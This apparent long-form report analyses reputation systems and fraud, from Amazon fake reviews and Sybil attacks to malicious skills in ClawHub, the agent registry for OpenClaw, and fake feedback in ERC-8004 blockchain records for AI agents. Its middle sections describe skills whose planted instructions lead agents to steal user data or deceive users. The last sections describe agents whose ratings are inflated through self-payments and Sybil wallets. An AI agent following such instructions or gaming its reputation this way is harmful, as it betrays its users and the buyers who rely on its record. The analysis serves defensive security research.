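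The increase in sales might have had other causes, because many sellers also cut prices and bought advertising at the same time. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used an unusually large purge of reviews by Amazon in March 2020. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting just before or during the purge and gained few reviews from it. Compared with these products, the others had a sales rank about 31% lower after recruiting began, and a lower rank means more sales. (The paper gives 45.5%, but its coefficient of −0.375 on the logarithm of sales rank works out at 31%.)

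### Removing fake reviews

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products that He et al. tracked, and most of the deleted reviews had five stars. Deletion took more than 100 days on average, with a median of 53. The median campaign to recruit fake reviewers lasted six days, so a typical seller had already made the extra sales before the reviews disappeared.

Amazon blocks many more fake reviews before anyone sees them. It says it stopped more than 200 million suspected fakes in 2020 and more than 250 million in 2023. Amazon (2024) reported the 2023 figure when it sued a website accused of selling reviews. For 2024, it reported more than 275 million and said its legal actions that year had shut down over 40 review brokers and related websites. For 2025, it reports only "hundreds of millions" of blocked reviews and more than 100 closed websites, some of which ran other scams.

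These totals can rise because more people submit fakes or because Amazon catches a larger share of them, and they don't include the fakes that got through. Like the number of defrauded cards, they can't be used to estimate the exploiter share. The Facebook study can't be used for this either, because it started from sellers who were buying reviews rather than a random sample of all sellers.

The evidence on who gains and who loses is better. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) models Amazon shoppers using data on products that bought fake reviews and a survey of how common shoppers believe fake reviews to be. In its simulations, fake reviews shift sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones, leave shoppers worse off, and ultimately harm Amazon too. Most of the harm to shoppers comes from buying worse products. Mistrust of ratings also leads to poor choices, but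 it makes sellers compete harder on price, which offsets most of the harm from those choices.

The UCLA Anderson Review reports, however, that in this model quietly removing fakes costs Amazon more revenue in the short run than any other policy, because it ends the inflated sales without making shoppers trust the remaining reviews. The most profitable policy would be to convince shoppers that enforcement is strict while blocking only enough fakes to make that believable. A platform that followed this policy would tolerate some fake reviews, much as a shop with high margins accepts some stolen cards. Warning shoppers is not a simple remedy. In *Fake reviews and naive consumers*, Knapp models fakes that blend in with real reviews and finds that making more people aware of them has opposite effects on naive and aware shoppers.

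### Why newcomers pay for cheap identities

Bad ratings restrain sellers only if they can't escape them by whitewashing, which means abandoning an account and starting again under a new identity. In 1998 the *New York Times* journalist Denise Grady reported a similar case in online support groups. A woman faked an eating disorder to win sympathy in one group. When the members found her out, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group expelled her too, she joined a third.

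Friedman and Resnick model this with a game in which two players each earn 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 2 and leaves the other with −1. After every round, a fraction α of the players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can see what each name has done.

If players can't change names, a mild rule is enough to keep everyone honest. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the last round, and defect against anyone who broke it. A player who cheats gains 1 point immediately but loses 2 in the next round if still present, so cheating has no expected net gain as long as α, the chance that a player leaves before the next round, is at most one half.

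This rule fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and everyone will cooperate with them again. Honesty can survive if newcomers have to cooperate while established players defect against them. A player who changes names then loses the same 2 points as they would from being punished, so established players have no reason to cheat one another.

The dues also fall on honest newcomers. If a tenth of players are new in each round, 18% of pairs match a newcomer with an established player. Each of these pairs earns 1 point in total instead of 2, which lowers the average payoff by about 9% even if newcomers cooperate with each other. An honest player who stays for ten rounds loses about 1.8 points to dues on average and recovers about half of that by collecting dues from others. The system is hardest on occasional participants, because someone who leaves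 after one or two rounds recovers almost nothing.

In one alternative without dues, everyone, including newcomers, cooperates until someone defects, and then everyone defects forever. This threat discourages cheating, but a single vandal or mistyped command would end all cooperation in the market. Friedman and Resnick prove that once a small fraction of players are malicious or make mistakes, no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than the one with dues.

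A marketplace could instead treat newcomers well and charge for new names. The fee must be at least as much as a cheat can gain under one name. In the market example, a seller who can cheat five buyers before the first bad rating gains an extra $5, so a new name must cost at least $5. An honest seller who earns $1 a sale and expects only three sales would then stay away. A refundable deposit would be easier on this seller, if the operator can tell who deserves to get it back.

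Friedman and Resnick prefer a third arrangement, in which a certificate provider gives each person exactly one name per marketplace. The name need not reveal who the person is, and encryption can keep it separate from the names the same person uses elsewhere. Newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment at first, because a cheat can't come back under a new name. The arrangement depends on the provider recognizing when somebody applies twice.

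### One party with many names

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the Microsoft researcher John Douceur showed how hard it is to do without such a provider. A computer that knows others only through the messages they send can't tell how many of them belong to the same owner. It can set them a test that uses up a scarce resource, such as a puzzle that keeps an ordinary laptop busy for a minute. But a server 500 times as fast can solve 500 puzzles in that minute and pass as 500 participants. If the tests take place at different times, even one laptop can pass repeatedly under new names.

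Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If a new member needs only three others to vouch for it, an attacker with three accepted names can introduce any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that all participants have nearly equal resources and take the test at the same time. Charging for names can make the attack unprofitable, though it remains possible.

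A seller with many names can use some to cheat and others to praise itself. On Amazon, this is more expensive when a review requires a purchase, because the platform takes a commission on each sale. This protection is much weaker for a digital service sold without a commission. If production costs are 5% of the price and the payment fee is 1%, the calculation used for the Amazon products puts the cost of a fake review at 6% of the price and the earnings from a genuine sale at 95%. One extra sale would pay for almost 16 fake reviews. Researchers have since measured this kind of self-review in blockchain records for AI agents.

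### Why good reputations fade

Even truthful ratings from real customers may not keep a seller honest forever. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004), the economists Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson studied a seller whose customers see results but not effort, so a bad result may be due to cheating or bad luck. Customers initially believe the seller might be a type that is always honest, which gives a seller who isn't a reason to behave like one. The paper proves that this can't last, because customers eventually learn that the seller isn't that type and stop giving them the benefit of the doubt.

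Suppose a careful seller satisfies 95% of customers and a careless one satisfies half. The product is worth $100 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and customers pay what they expect it to be worth.

| Customers' belief that the seller is careful | Belief after one bad result | Fall in the price they will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | $19.18 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | $0.40 |

When customers trust a seller almost completely, the seller loses only 40 cents from a bad result, because they blame bad luck. The seller can therefore cut corners and lose little. But if it does so often enough, customers stop blaming luck and the seller loses its reputation.

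Mailath and Samuelson had found a related effect in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001), which models firms that differ in competence. Competent firms work hard to show that they aren't incompetent, but they keep doing so only if customers continue to suspect that an incompetent owner may have taken over.

In the models, customers only have to believe that a seller might be bad for the other sellers to stay honest, and a very small inflow of bad sellers could sustain that belief. The effect also depends on noisy results, because buyers who can tell for certain that a seller cheated can refuse to deal with it again, whatever they thought of it before. Never shipping the goods is much clearer evidence of cheating than sometimes shipping disappointing ones, so ratings should keep working longer against outright theft than against poor quality.

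### How far ratings can reduce the exploiter share

Ratings reduce the exploiter share mostly by deterring sellers who expect to stay. For example, a marketplace might have 1,000 sellers who would all cheat if it were profitable. If 900 of them expect at least 99 more sales and buyers see bad ratings within 68 sales, those 900 will be honest under the earlier assumptions. The other 100 expect to leave soon and may cheat anyway. If they all do, ratings will have lowered the exploiter share from 100% to 10%, but better ratings would do little to deter a seller on its last sale.

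An operator can counter cheats who keep returning under new names by publishing bad ratings sooner or by making names more expensive. Publishing ratings sooner is better where possible, because honest newcomers would also have to pay more for names.

Delays in ratings are more serious when the sellers are software, because software can act much faster than people. Suppose a seller of two-cent weather forecasts handles 10,000 requests an hour and invents every answer. If the first bad rating appears after an hour, the seller has taken $200, so a new name would have to cost at least that much to deter it. If the rating appeared within a second, the seller would have taken about six cents. But even if buyers can report an invented forecast instantly, they may not discover it was invented until the next day.

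AI buyers could fix some of the failures of eBay's rating system. If their developers set them up to do so, they can read every review before each purchase and rate every seller afterward, without being swayed by fear or politeness. But many copies of the same AI buyer are likely to share the same weaknesses. A fake review that fools one copy may fool all of them, whereas human shoppers differ in what they find suspicious.

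Ratings also become harder to interpret, because the owner of a well-rated agent can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the name. The rating then describes a program that is no longer running. If buyers could verify which program they were dealing with, copying would make ratings more informative, since experience with one copy would be evidence about all the others. That evidence would still be incomplete, because an owner can give two identical copies different instructions.

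The condition for honesty also assumes that the seller who cheats is the one who loses the future sales. An owner who runs 1,000 copies of an agent under separate names can let one cheat and then shut it down, while the other 999 keep their good records. If ratings attach to the owner instead, cheating by one copy puts the future sales of all 1,000 at risk.

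## Malicious add-ons in ClawHub, a public registry for AI agents

ClawHub is a public registry of add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw. Xiong and Zhang found in *After the Party* (2026) that about 78% of its listings had neither a star nor a comment in June 2026. Ratings therefore offer little protection, and people choosing an add-on depend mostly on automated security scans. Several teams have counted the malicious add-ons since the registry opened, and others have tested how many the scans miss.

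### OpenClaw and its skills

OpenClaw runs on its user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It can read files, run commands and use online services. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it as a weekend project in November 2025. According to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw took its present name on January 29, 2026, the same day ClawHub appeared, and gained 60,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub within four days.

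The add-ons, called skills, are folders built around a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, which the agent reads when a task seems to call for it. Some skills also contain programs. A skill for summarizing spreadsheets might tell the agent to open a file, run a program from the folder and write up the result. Unless restricted, the agent does this with its user's permissions, so a malicious skill can reach any passwords, messages and cryptocurrency wallets the user can.

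*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub by submitting a SKILL.md file, and nobody had to review it first. The waiting period was a weak barrier because an attacker could open many accounts on the same day and use them all a week later.

### Counting malicious skills

Within days of OpenClaw's sudden popularity, Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, made the first full count of malicious skills in the registry. He used his own OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then available and checked each finding himself. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills, and a February 16 update raises the total to 824, as the registry had grown past 10,700 skills.

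The registry later published its own figures in *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, with a snapshot from May 31 that labels every skill clean, suspicious or malicious. The team comes from the foundation that runs OpenClaw and from NVIDIA, which supplies one of the scanners. Three weeks after the snapshot, Xiong and Zhang collected the labels then shown on ClawHub, including those from VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that combines results from about 70 antivirus programs.

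| Date in 2026 | Basis of the count | Malicious | Suspicious | Skills in registry | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Koi's audit | 341 | not counted | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| February 16 | Koi's continued scanning | 824 | not counted | over 10,700 | 7.7% |
| May 31 | Registry's automated verdict | 206 | 25,504 | 67,453 | 0.3% |
| June 22 | VirusTotal's label | 210 | 4,643 | 65,175 | 0.3% |

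The 12% and 0.3% in the last column, four months apart, aren't comparable because the rows measure different things. Koi's 824 is a running total of everything it had found. It had already reported the first 341 for removal, so fewer than 824 may have been in the registry on February 16. The May snapshot leaves out skills that had been deleted by then. The registry had already recognized the remaining 206 as malicious, and it blocks downloads of those. Users were still exposed to the malicious skills it had missed, which aren't included in the table.

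The definitions also differ. Koi looked for skills that attack the people who install them, while the registry's "malicious" verdict also covers some tools that help their users abuse others, such as a browsing skill advertised as a way to get past websites' bot checks. The registry's "suspicious" verdict means that users should be cautious. One skill with that verdict is a genuine remote control for Roku television devices, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, but it doesn't fully disclose the ways it can receive commands. Koc and colleagues warn against treating their labels as ground truth and decline to estimate how common malicious skills are.

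The registry's growth alone would have produced most of the apparent fall in the share of malicious skills. The registry grew almost 24-fold from February to May, so if the number of malicious skills had stayed at 341, their share would still have dropped from 12% to 0.5%.

No comparable count seems to exist for the autumn. Yang, Ying and colleagues collected 85,130 ClawHub skills for *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), published in November. They found that NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, advised against installing 45.8% of the skills it had assessed. That figure reflects how the scanner judges skills more than how many are malicious. In March, ClawHub's warnings had covered a similar share, 46.8%. In *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues compared flagged skills from several sources with the software projects they belonged to, and only 15 of 2,887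 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Their check works only where a public project exists, and a good match doesn't prove a skill harmless, but the result suggests that most warnings are false alarms.

Stricter standards of evidence give much lower shares. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed malicious behavior by running suspect skills, and found 157 malicious skills among 98,380 from public sources, or 0.16%. Yang and colleagues then reviewed those 157 by hand and judged that 95 were meant to harm the user, which would lower the share to 0.10%. They also examined another collection of 703 skills from public registries that had been reported as malicious. Only 193 were distinct, and they confirmed 148 of those.

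Counts of malicious skills can also include careless ones. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports an analysis in which 283 of 3,984 ClawHub skills, about 7%, exposed passwords or similar secrets. Most of their publishers were presumably honest but wrote bad software.

### One campaign, twelve accounts

Of the 341 malicious skills in Koi's first audit, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Outside that campaign, the audit found 6 malicious skills among the remaining 2,522, or 0.24%. That is close to the 0.3% in the May snapshot, although the two counts use different methods. The early figure of 12% may reflect one busy group of attackers on top of a much lower background rate.

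A wider count reached 1,184 malicious skills. Li, Wu and colleagues report that investigators traced them to twelve accounts, and that 677 of them (57%) came from one account. As with spam, very few operators were responsible, possibly fewer than twelve.

Some simple measures are effective when so few accounts publish so many skills, as with the twelve accounts that published 1,184. If each new account could have published only five skills until someone reviewed its work, those twelve could have published only 60, and publishing all 1,184 would have taken 237 accounts. The limit would do much less against an attacker who needs only one or two successful skills.

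### Scanning since February

In February, OpenClaw began scanning every uploaded skill with VirusTotal. According to The Hacker News, ClawHub automatically approves skills rated benign, adds a warning to those rated suspicious, and blocks downloads of those rated malicious. It rescans every active skill daily, and signed-in users can report skills. OpenClaw's maintainers said the scans were "not a silver bullet".

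Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the registry between February and May and found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked. One account uploaded two of them on May 17. Both used the same kind of false installation instructions as the February campaign and led to programs that steal data from Apple computers. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly described a third skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

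The remaining two add-ons made money by deceiving the people who relied on them, but neither resembled a conventional virus. One posed as a financial adviser and sent users to banks and brokers through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator then bought a new token at the lowest price before allocating any to the agents.

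OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Five is a minimum, because the researchers looked for striking cases rather than drawing a random sample. Their findings show that malicious uploads continued for more than three months after the first purge, and that at least one skill stayed on the registry for about two months after it was exposed.

Attackers can also move to another registry, much as card thieves moved from counterfeit cards to online purchases. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign on Vercel's registry, skills.sh, where one family of credential-stealing skills reached 1.7 million installations by August. That figure counts installations, not people. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that a skill from a separate campaign, which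 began in July, was still on skills.sh in late November after passing three scans. A low share of malicious skills in ClawHub is therefore weak evidence that people who use agent skills have become safer overall.

The share of skills that are malicious is a poor measure of harm, even within one registry. Xiong and Zhang found that the top tenth of ClawHub's skills had 47% of its 62 million downloads, while the bottom half had 19%. If 206 malicious skills each had the median of 515 downloads, they would account for 0.17% of the total, while a single malicious skill with a million downloads would account for about ten times as much.

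### Scanners that rarely agree

By the end of May, three kinds of scanner covered about 98% of the registry. Koc and colleagues counted how many of the 67,453 skills each one flagged as suspicious or malicious.

| Scanner | What it mainly examines | Skills flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | known malware and bad web addresses | 5,225 | 7.7% |
| Static analysis | dangerous patterns in code and text | 4,434 | 6.6% |
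| SkillSpector | what the instructions let the agent do | 32,856 | 48.7% |

Together, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, but only 468 were flagged by all three, and 82% were flagged by only one. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both, which is only slightly more overlap than chance would produce.

Some disagreement between the scanners is reasonable because they check for different dangers. SkillSpector gave its maximum risk score to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files. The skill needs access to private notes and openly discloses this, so the registry classified it as clean.

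Koc and colleagues also emphasize that SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, while VirusTotal flagged 150. They take this as a sign that the two tools detect different kinds of threat. But the other 192 skills have no SkillSpector result. SkillSpector flagged every malicious skill that has one, so the comparison doesn't show that it overlooks malware.

The verdicts are also not fully independent of the scanners, because a language model reaches them after reading the scanners' results, along with information about the publisher and the skill's history. When a verdict agrees with a scanner, it may be only because the model relied on that scanner's result. No scanner had flagged 50 of the 206 malicious skills, so the model based those verdicts on the other information.

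A scanner may give different verdicts on the same skill. Yang and colleagues ran AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that ClawHub also uses, on the 95 malicious skills they had confirmed. It caught 73% of them with one language model, 47% with a second and 9.5% with a third. When they ran it three times with the same model on those skills and 34 harmless ones, the verdict changed between runs for 64% of the skills.

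### A comparison with human judgment

Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners with human reviewers to find out how often the scanners are right. They started with the 61,990 listings for which all three scanners had given a usable result in June. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of these. The team then kept only listings whose files exactly matched a copy archived on March 20, so that the reviewers would see what the scanners had seen. That left 276 skills, and at least one scanner had flagged 122 of them.

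They randomly sampled 180 of these 276 skills, 80 flagged by at least one scanner and 100 flagged by none, and included every combination of flags at least once. Two experienced annotators judged each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 of the 180 skills deserved a flag. The final figures weight each sampled skill by the number of skills it represents among the 276.

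Sensitivity is the share of skills deserving a flag that a scanner catches. The false alarm rate is the share of the remaining skills that it flags by mistake. Together, Xiong and Zhang's figures imply that about 39% of the 276 skills deserved a flag. The last column shows the estimate based on each scanner alone.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Share it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner based on a language model | 61.06% | 18.72% | 35% |
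| Static analysis | 21.67% | 4.62% | 11% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15.46% | 19% |

Three scanners would thus have reported rates of 35%, 11% and 19% for the same skills. The first is close to the human figure partly by luck, because its false alarms nearly offset the cases it missed. Using all three together still misses cases, since the annotators judged that 24% of the skills none of them flagged deserved a flag.

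The 276 skills are less than half a percent of the listings they came from, and all of them had gone unchanged since March, so they may not resemble newer or frequently updated skills. More importantly, a flag meant that a skill raised a definite concern about privacy, money or something similar that a person should review. That is much broader than malice, so the 39% is not an estimate of how many skills are malicious, and a scanner that catches 22% of the concerns might catch more or less than 22% of the malware.

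### What missed cases do to the estimate

Suppose a fraction x of skills is malicious, and a scanner has sensitivity s and false alarm rate f. It then flags

share flagged = sx + f(1 − x)

and solving for x gives the true share:

x = (share flagged − f)/(s − f)

If there are no false alarms, this equals the share flagged divided by the sensitivity. The next table applies this formula to the 206 malicious verdicts from May, using the highest and lowest sensitivities that Xiong and Zhang measured.

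| Share of malicious skills caught | Malicious skills in total | Missed | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 206 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 61.06% | 337 | 131 | 0.5% |
| 21.67% | 951 | 745 | 1.4% |

The calculation shows how much the estimate depends on sensitivity, but it doesn't set limits on the true share. The registry combines results from several scanners, which together may catch more than any one of them. Some of the 206 may be false alarms or may not be attacks on the user.

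False alarms cause more trouble when malicious skills are rare. With a false alarm rate of 4.62%, a scanner would flag about 3,116 skills in a registry of 67,453 that contained no malicious ones. If 0.5% were malicious and the scanner caught 21.67% of them, it would flag about 3,174. Nobody could use these totals to tell which registry contained malicious skills, especially as the scanner's actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 8%.

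An inaccurate scanner can make a harmless registry appear full of malicious skills. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a Cisco scanner using a small language model caught 85% of malicious skills but also flagged 40 of 60 harmless ones. Yang and colleagues tested Cisco's scanner with other models on different skills and measured a false alarm rate of about 17%. If a report counts every flagged skill as malicious, its estimate may mostly reflect which model the scanner used.

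Human review of a random sample would give a better estimate, though it takes a lot of work. On May 31, ClawHub had 31,853 skills that no scanner had flagged. If reviewers checked 600 of these at random and found nothing malicious, they could be 95% confident that less than about 0.5% of the unflagged skills were malicious. That could still be as many as 159 skills, almost as many as the registry had caught. Lowering the limit to 16 skills would require checking about 6,000 and again finding nothing malicious.

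### A purge followed by a trickle

The record fits a large campaign that the registry mostly cleared, followed by a smaller flow of new malicious skills. It gives little support to a stable mix at 12% or any other level. A mix maintained by selection should recover after a purge, but there were fewer known malicious skills in May than in February, even though the registry was far larger. The scanners miss a lot, so some recovery could have gone unnoticed. No figures are available on what malicious skills earned before and after the purge, which would be the best test of whether attackers do better when they are rare.

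The new uploads in May and the deletions after Unit 42's report fit a pattern in which malicious skills are added and removed at similar rates. Neither rate is known, but one undetected upload every two days would keep 30 malicious skills in the registry if each stayed up for 60 days, or 5 if each stayed up for 10.

The share of malicious skills could rise again even if attackers did nothing differently. Honest publishers added skills quickly in the spring, and 26,229 of the listings visible in June dated from March alone. Between June 22 and July 14, the registry grew by only 2,921. If malicious uploads continued at a steady rate while honest ones slowed, malicious skills would make up a larger part of each month's additions.

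Some of what remains is probably exploitation that the registry tolerates. It leaves suspicious skills available with a warning, and in May these made up 38% of the registry, or 25,504 skills. If 1% of them were malicious (a hypothetical rate), there would be 255 malicious skills, more than the 206 the registry had blocked. Blocking all the suspicious skills would stop these, but it would also block 99 other skills for each malicious one.

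The main obstacle is the time people need to review suspicious skills, rather than the price of scanning. At the costs Yang and colleagues measured, scanning all 85,130 skills once would cost between about $34 and $47,000, depending on the scanner and model, and the more expensive combinations were no more accurate. At ten minutes per skill, reviewing the 25,504 suspicious ones would take one person more than two years of full-time work. The registry would therefore gain most from a scanner that raised few enough false alarms for people to check every skill it flagged.

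## Reputation records for AI agents on public blockchains

ClawHub's operator can delete a malicious skill and ban the account that published it, but nobody has that power over records kept under ERC-8004, a standard for public records of AI agents and feedback about them. The records are stored on blockchains, databases that many computers copy and update together under fixed rules, so no single company can delete an entry or turn a user away. Anyone can create an account, called a wallet, for free and without giving a name. Adding an entry costs a small fee in the blockchain's own currency. Buyers who rely on these records therefore need a way to tell whether the feedback is genuine.

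### What the records contain

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registers for AI agents, and the first two went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. The identity register gives each agent a number and links to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it. The reputation register holds feedback. The third register was meant for independent checks of agents' work, but its developers withdrew it for redesign, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy.

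In Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a feedback entry contains a number, up to two labels and an optional link to a longer review, which can include proof of payment. The only firm restriction is that an agent's owner and authorized operators can't rate it, but an owner can get around this by using a second wallet. Early drafts also required reviewers to get the seller's permission. A participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread argued that this discouraged feedback without stopping Sybil attacks, and the deployed version has no such rule. The rule would also have let dishonest sellers refuse permission to the buyers they planned to cheat. A draft from that period already warned that false accounts could inflate scores, and left it to others to build reliable scores from the raw entries.

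An agent's owner can also sell its identity, and Singh points out that its reputation goes with it. A cheat can therefore go beyond whitewashing and buy an identity that already has a good record.

Feedback can refer to payments made through x402, the protocol in the weather forecast example. Most of these payments are in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.64 million x402 payments in 30 days on Base, another blockchain, worth $639,049 in total, or about 5.5 cents each. Card payments would be far too expensive for purchases this small. The paper cites a standard online card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents, which would make a one-cent purchase cost 31 cents.

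### Many agents, little evidence

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and feedback entry on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
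| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback without evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had both a valid file and a declared service. Many of the rest were placeholders. One template describing a trading agent accounted for 49,187 registrations, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. The number of registrations is therefore a poor denominator for the share of agents that are exploitative. A hundred dishonest sellers would be 0.06% of registered agents but about 0.8% of those with a valid file and a declared service.

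The registers have kept growing. On August 3, Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback entries across 26 blockchains. Their totals for Ethereum and Base are lower than those Xiong and colleagues found in May, so the two teams probably counted identities differently.

In the table, evidence of a dealing means a payment proof or a reference to a specific task in the linked review. Reviewers may not bother to provide either, so a lack of evidence doesn't prove that no dealing took place. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked the reviewers' wallets for payments. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent a USDC transfer of the kind x402 uses. The others might have used free services or paid from another wallet, but a buyer has little reason to rely on their reviews.

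### Tracing reviewers to a common source of money

A new wallet is empty, so its owner usually has to fund it from another wallet before paying any fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first funded it, then to that wallet's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers as likely Sybils if their trails led to the same source, then recalculated every agent's score without those reviewers.

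| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some of the groups look clearly coordinated. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 74% of all feedback on that blockchain (21,863 entries about 312 agents). Nearly three quarters of their ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a rating of 100. All but one of these wallets then became inactive.

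A shared source of money doesn't prove that one person controls the wallets, though. Two strangers who buy currency from the same exchange may both receive it from the exchange's wallet. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* describes a similar problem with companies that manage wallets for their customers' agents and fund them all from one account. If such a company had 1,000 customers and each left one honest review, the test could flag all 1,000. The test can also miss Sybils whose owner funds them from unrelated sources. The operator of the 80 wallets on Base sent the money through a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain), and the test doesn't count smart contracts as funders.

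The flags are hard to interpret even for feedback that came with a payment proof. On Base, the test flagged 92.6% of these entries, the same rate as for entries without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared proof doesn't indicate whether feedback is genuine, since nobody verifies it. But they also matched 669 of the entries to actual payments, and all but one of those payments went through the same marketplace's escrow account, which holds a buyer's money until the seller delivers. The reviewers could be sellers buying from themselves or real customers whose wallets have a common funder, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

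We also can't infer from the results how many sellers are dishonest, because anyone can rate an agent without its owner's knowledge. On Ethereum, the pattern looks like promotion. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents that had a valid file and a service, but only 9% of those with no file. Among agents that also had other feedback, flagged reviewers raised the typical score by 11 points. On Base, they had rated almost all the rated agents, including 98.5% of those with no file, and the typical change in score was only 0.2 points. Promoting an agent that nobody can hire brings little benefit, so some of the feedback on Base may come from automated rating services. Many of the labels there concern risk, which would fit that explanation.

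Xiong and colleagues show that buyers can't rely on the scores, but they leave open whether false feedback has caused any financial loss and how many buyers have been cheated because of it.

### Why an average is easy to move

An average of the raw entries may be meaningless even if every reviewer is honest, because the register accepts almost any number. Some entries are ratings out of 100, others are out of 5, and 730 entries on Base give an agent's revenue. Averaging a 4 out of 5 with an 80 out of 100 gives 42, although both reviewers were equally satisfied.

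Because rating values have no limits, one reviewer can also outweigh everyone else. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. An explorer run by Quicknode, a blockchain services company, prevents this by counting only ratings that are between 0 and 100 and have approved labels.

Limits don't stop someone who submits many ratings. Suppose an agent has n ratings that average m, the highest possible rating is M, and the target average is t. After k extra ratings of M, the average is (nm + kM)/(n + k). Setting this equal to t gives

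k = n(t − m)/(M − t)

rounded up to a whole number. With 10 ratings averaging 80 and a maximum of 100, reaching 90 takes 10 × 10/10 = 10 top ratings. Xiong and colleagues put the typical cost of a feedback entry on Base at $0.0027.

| Existing ratings, averaging 80 | Top ratings needed for 90 | Top ratings needed for 95 | Cost of reaching 95 on Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | $0.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | $0.08 |
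| 100 | 100 | 300 | $0.81 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | $8.10 |

Most agents are near the top of this table, since the average rated agent has two to seven feedback entries. On each of the three blockchains, the median agent needed just one more top rating to reach 90.

Sabotage can take even fewer ratings. If a seller has n ratings averaging m, lowering the average to t takes n(m − t)/t ratings of zero. An honest seller with 10 ratings averaging 90 falls below 80 after two zeros.

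Using the median instead of the average would protect against a single extreme rating, but not against many fake accounts. If an agent has ten ratings of 80, adding ten ratings of 100 raises both the median and the average to 90. Limiting each wallet to one rating wouldn't help much either, because anyone can create more wallets for free.

To estimate what a better score might be worth, Xiong and colleagues looked at the x402 payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents with attributable payments, the median total was $0.70, 259 times the cost of one feedback entry. This comparison slightly overstates the attacker's gain, because an agent's past revenue isn't the same as the extra profit from a better score, but the sums are so small that the difference hardly matters. If a service cost almost nothing to provide, one extra sale at the 5.5-cent average that Jin and colleagues found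 would cover about 20 false ratings.

### Why proof of payment isn't enough

Xiong and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, tying each review to a verified payment. This would make sabotage more expensive, because a saboteur would have to pay the seller under attack. It would do much less against self-promotion, since a seller that pays itself gets the money back.

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base and classed 21% as fictitious, mostly wallets paying themselves. Another 64% were between wallets in the same linked group. One operator sent 31.6 million payments to its own collecting wallet, then returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had supplied it. This cost the operator only $6,917, or about 0.02 cents per payment, because the facilitators covered the blockchain fees. Ranking sellers by their number of payments would therefore reward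 this activity.

In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman studied reputation scores calculated from a network of links between participants, such as ratings or payments. They called a score symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and not on who the participants are. They proved that every symmetric score is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, except trivial scores such as one that is the same for everyone.

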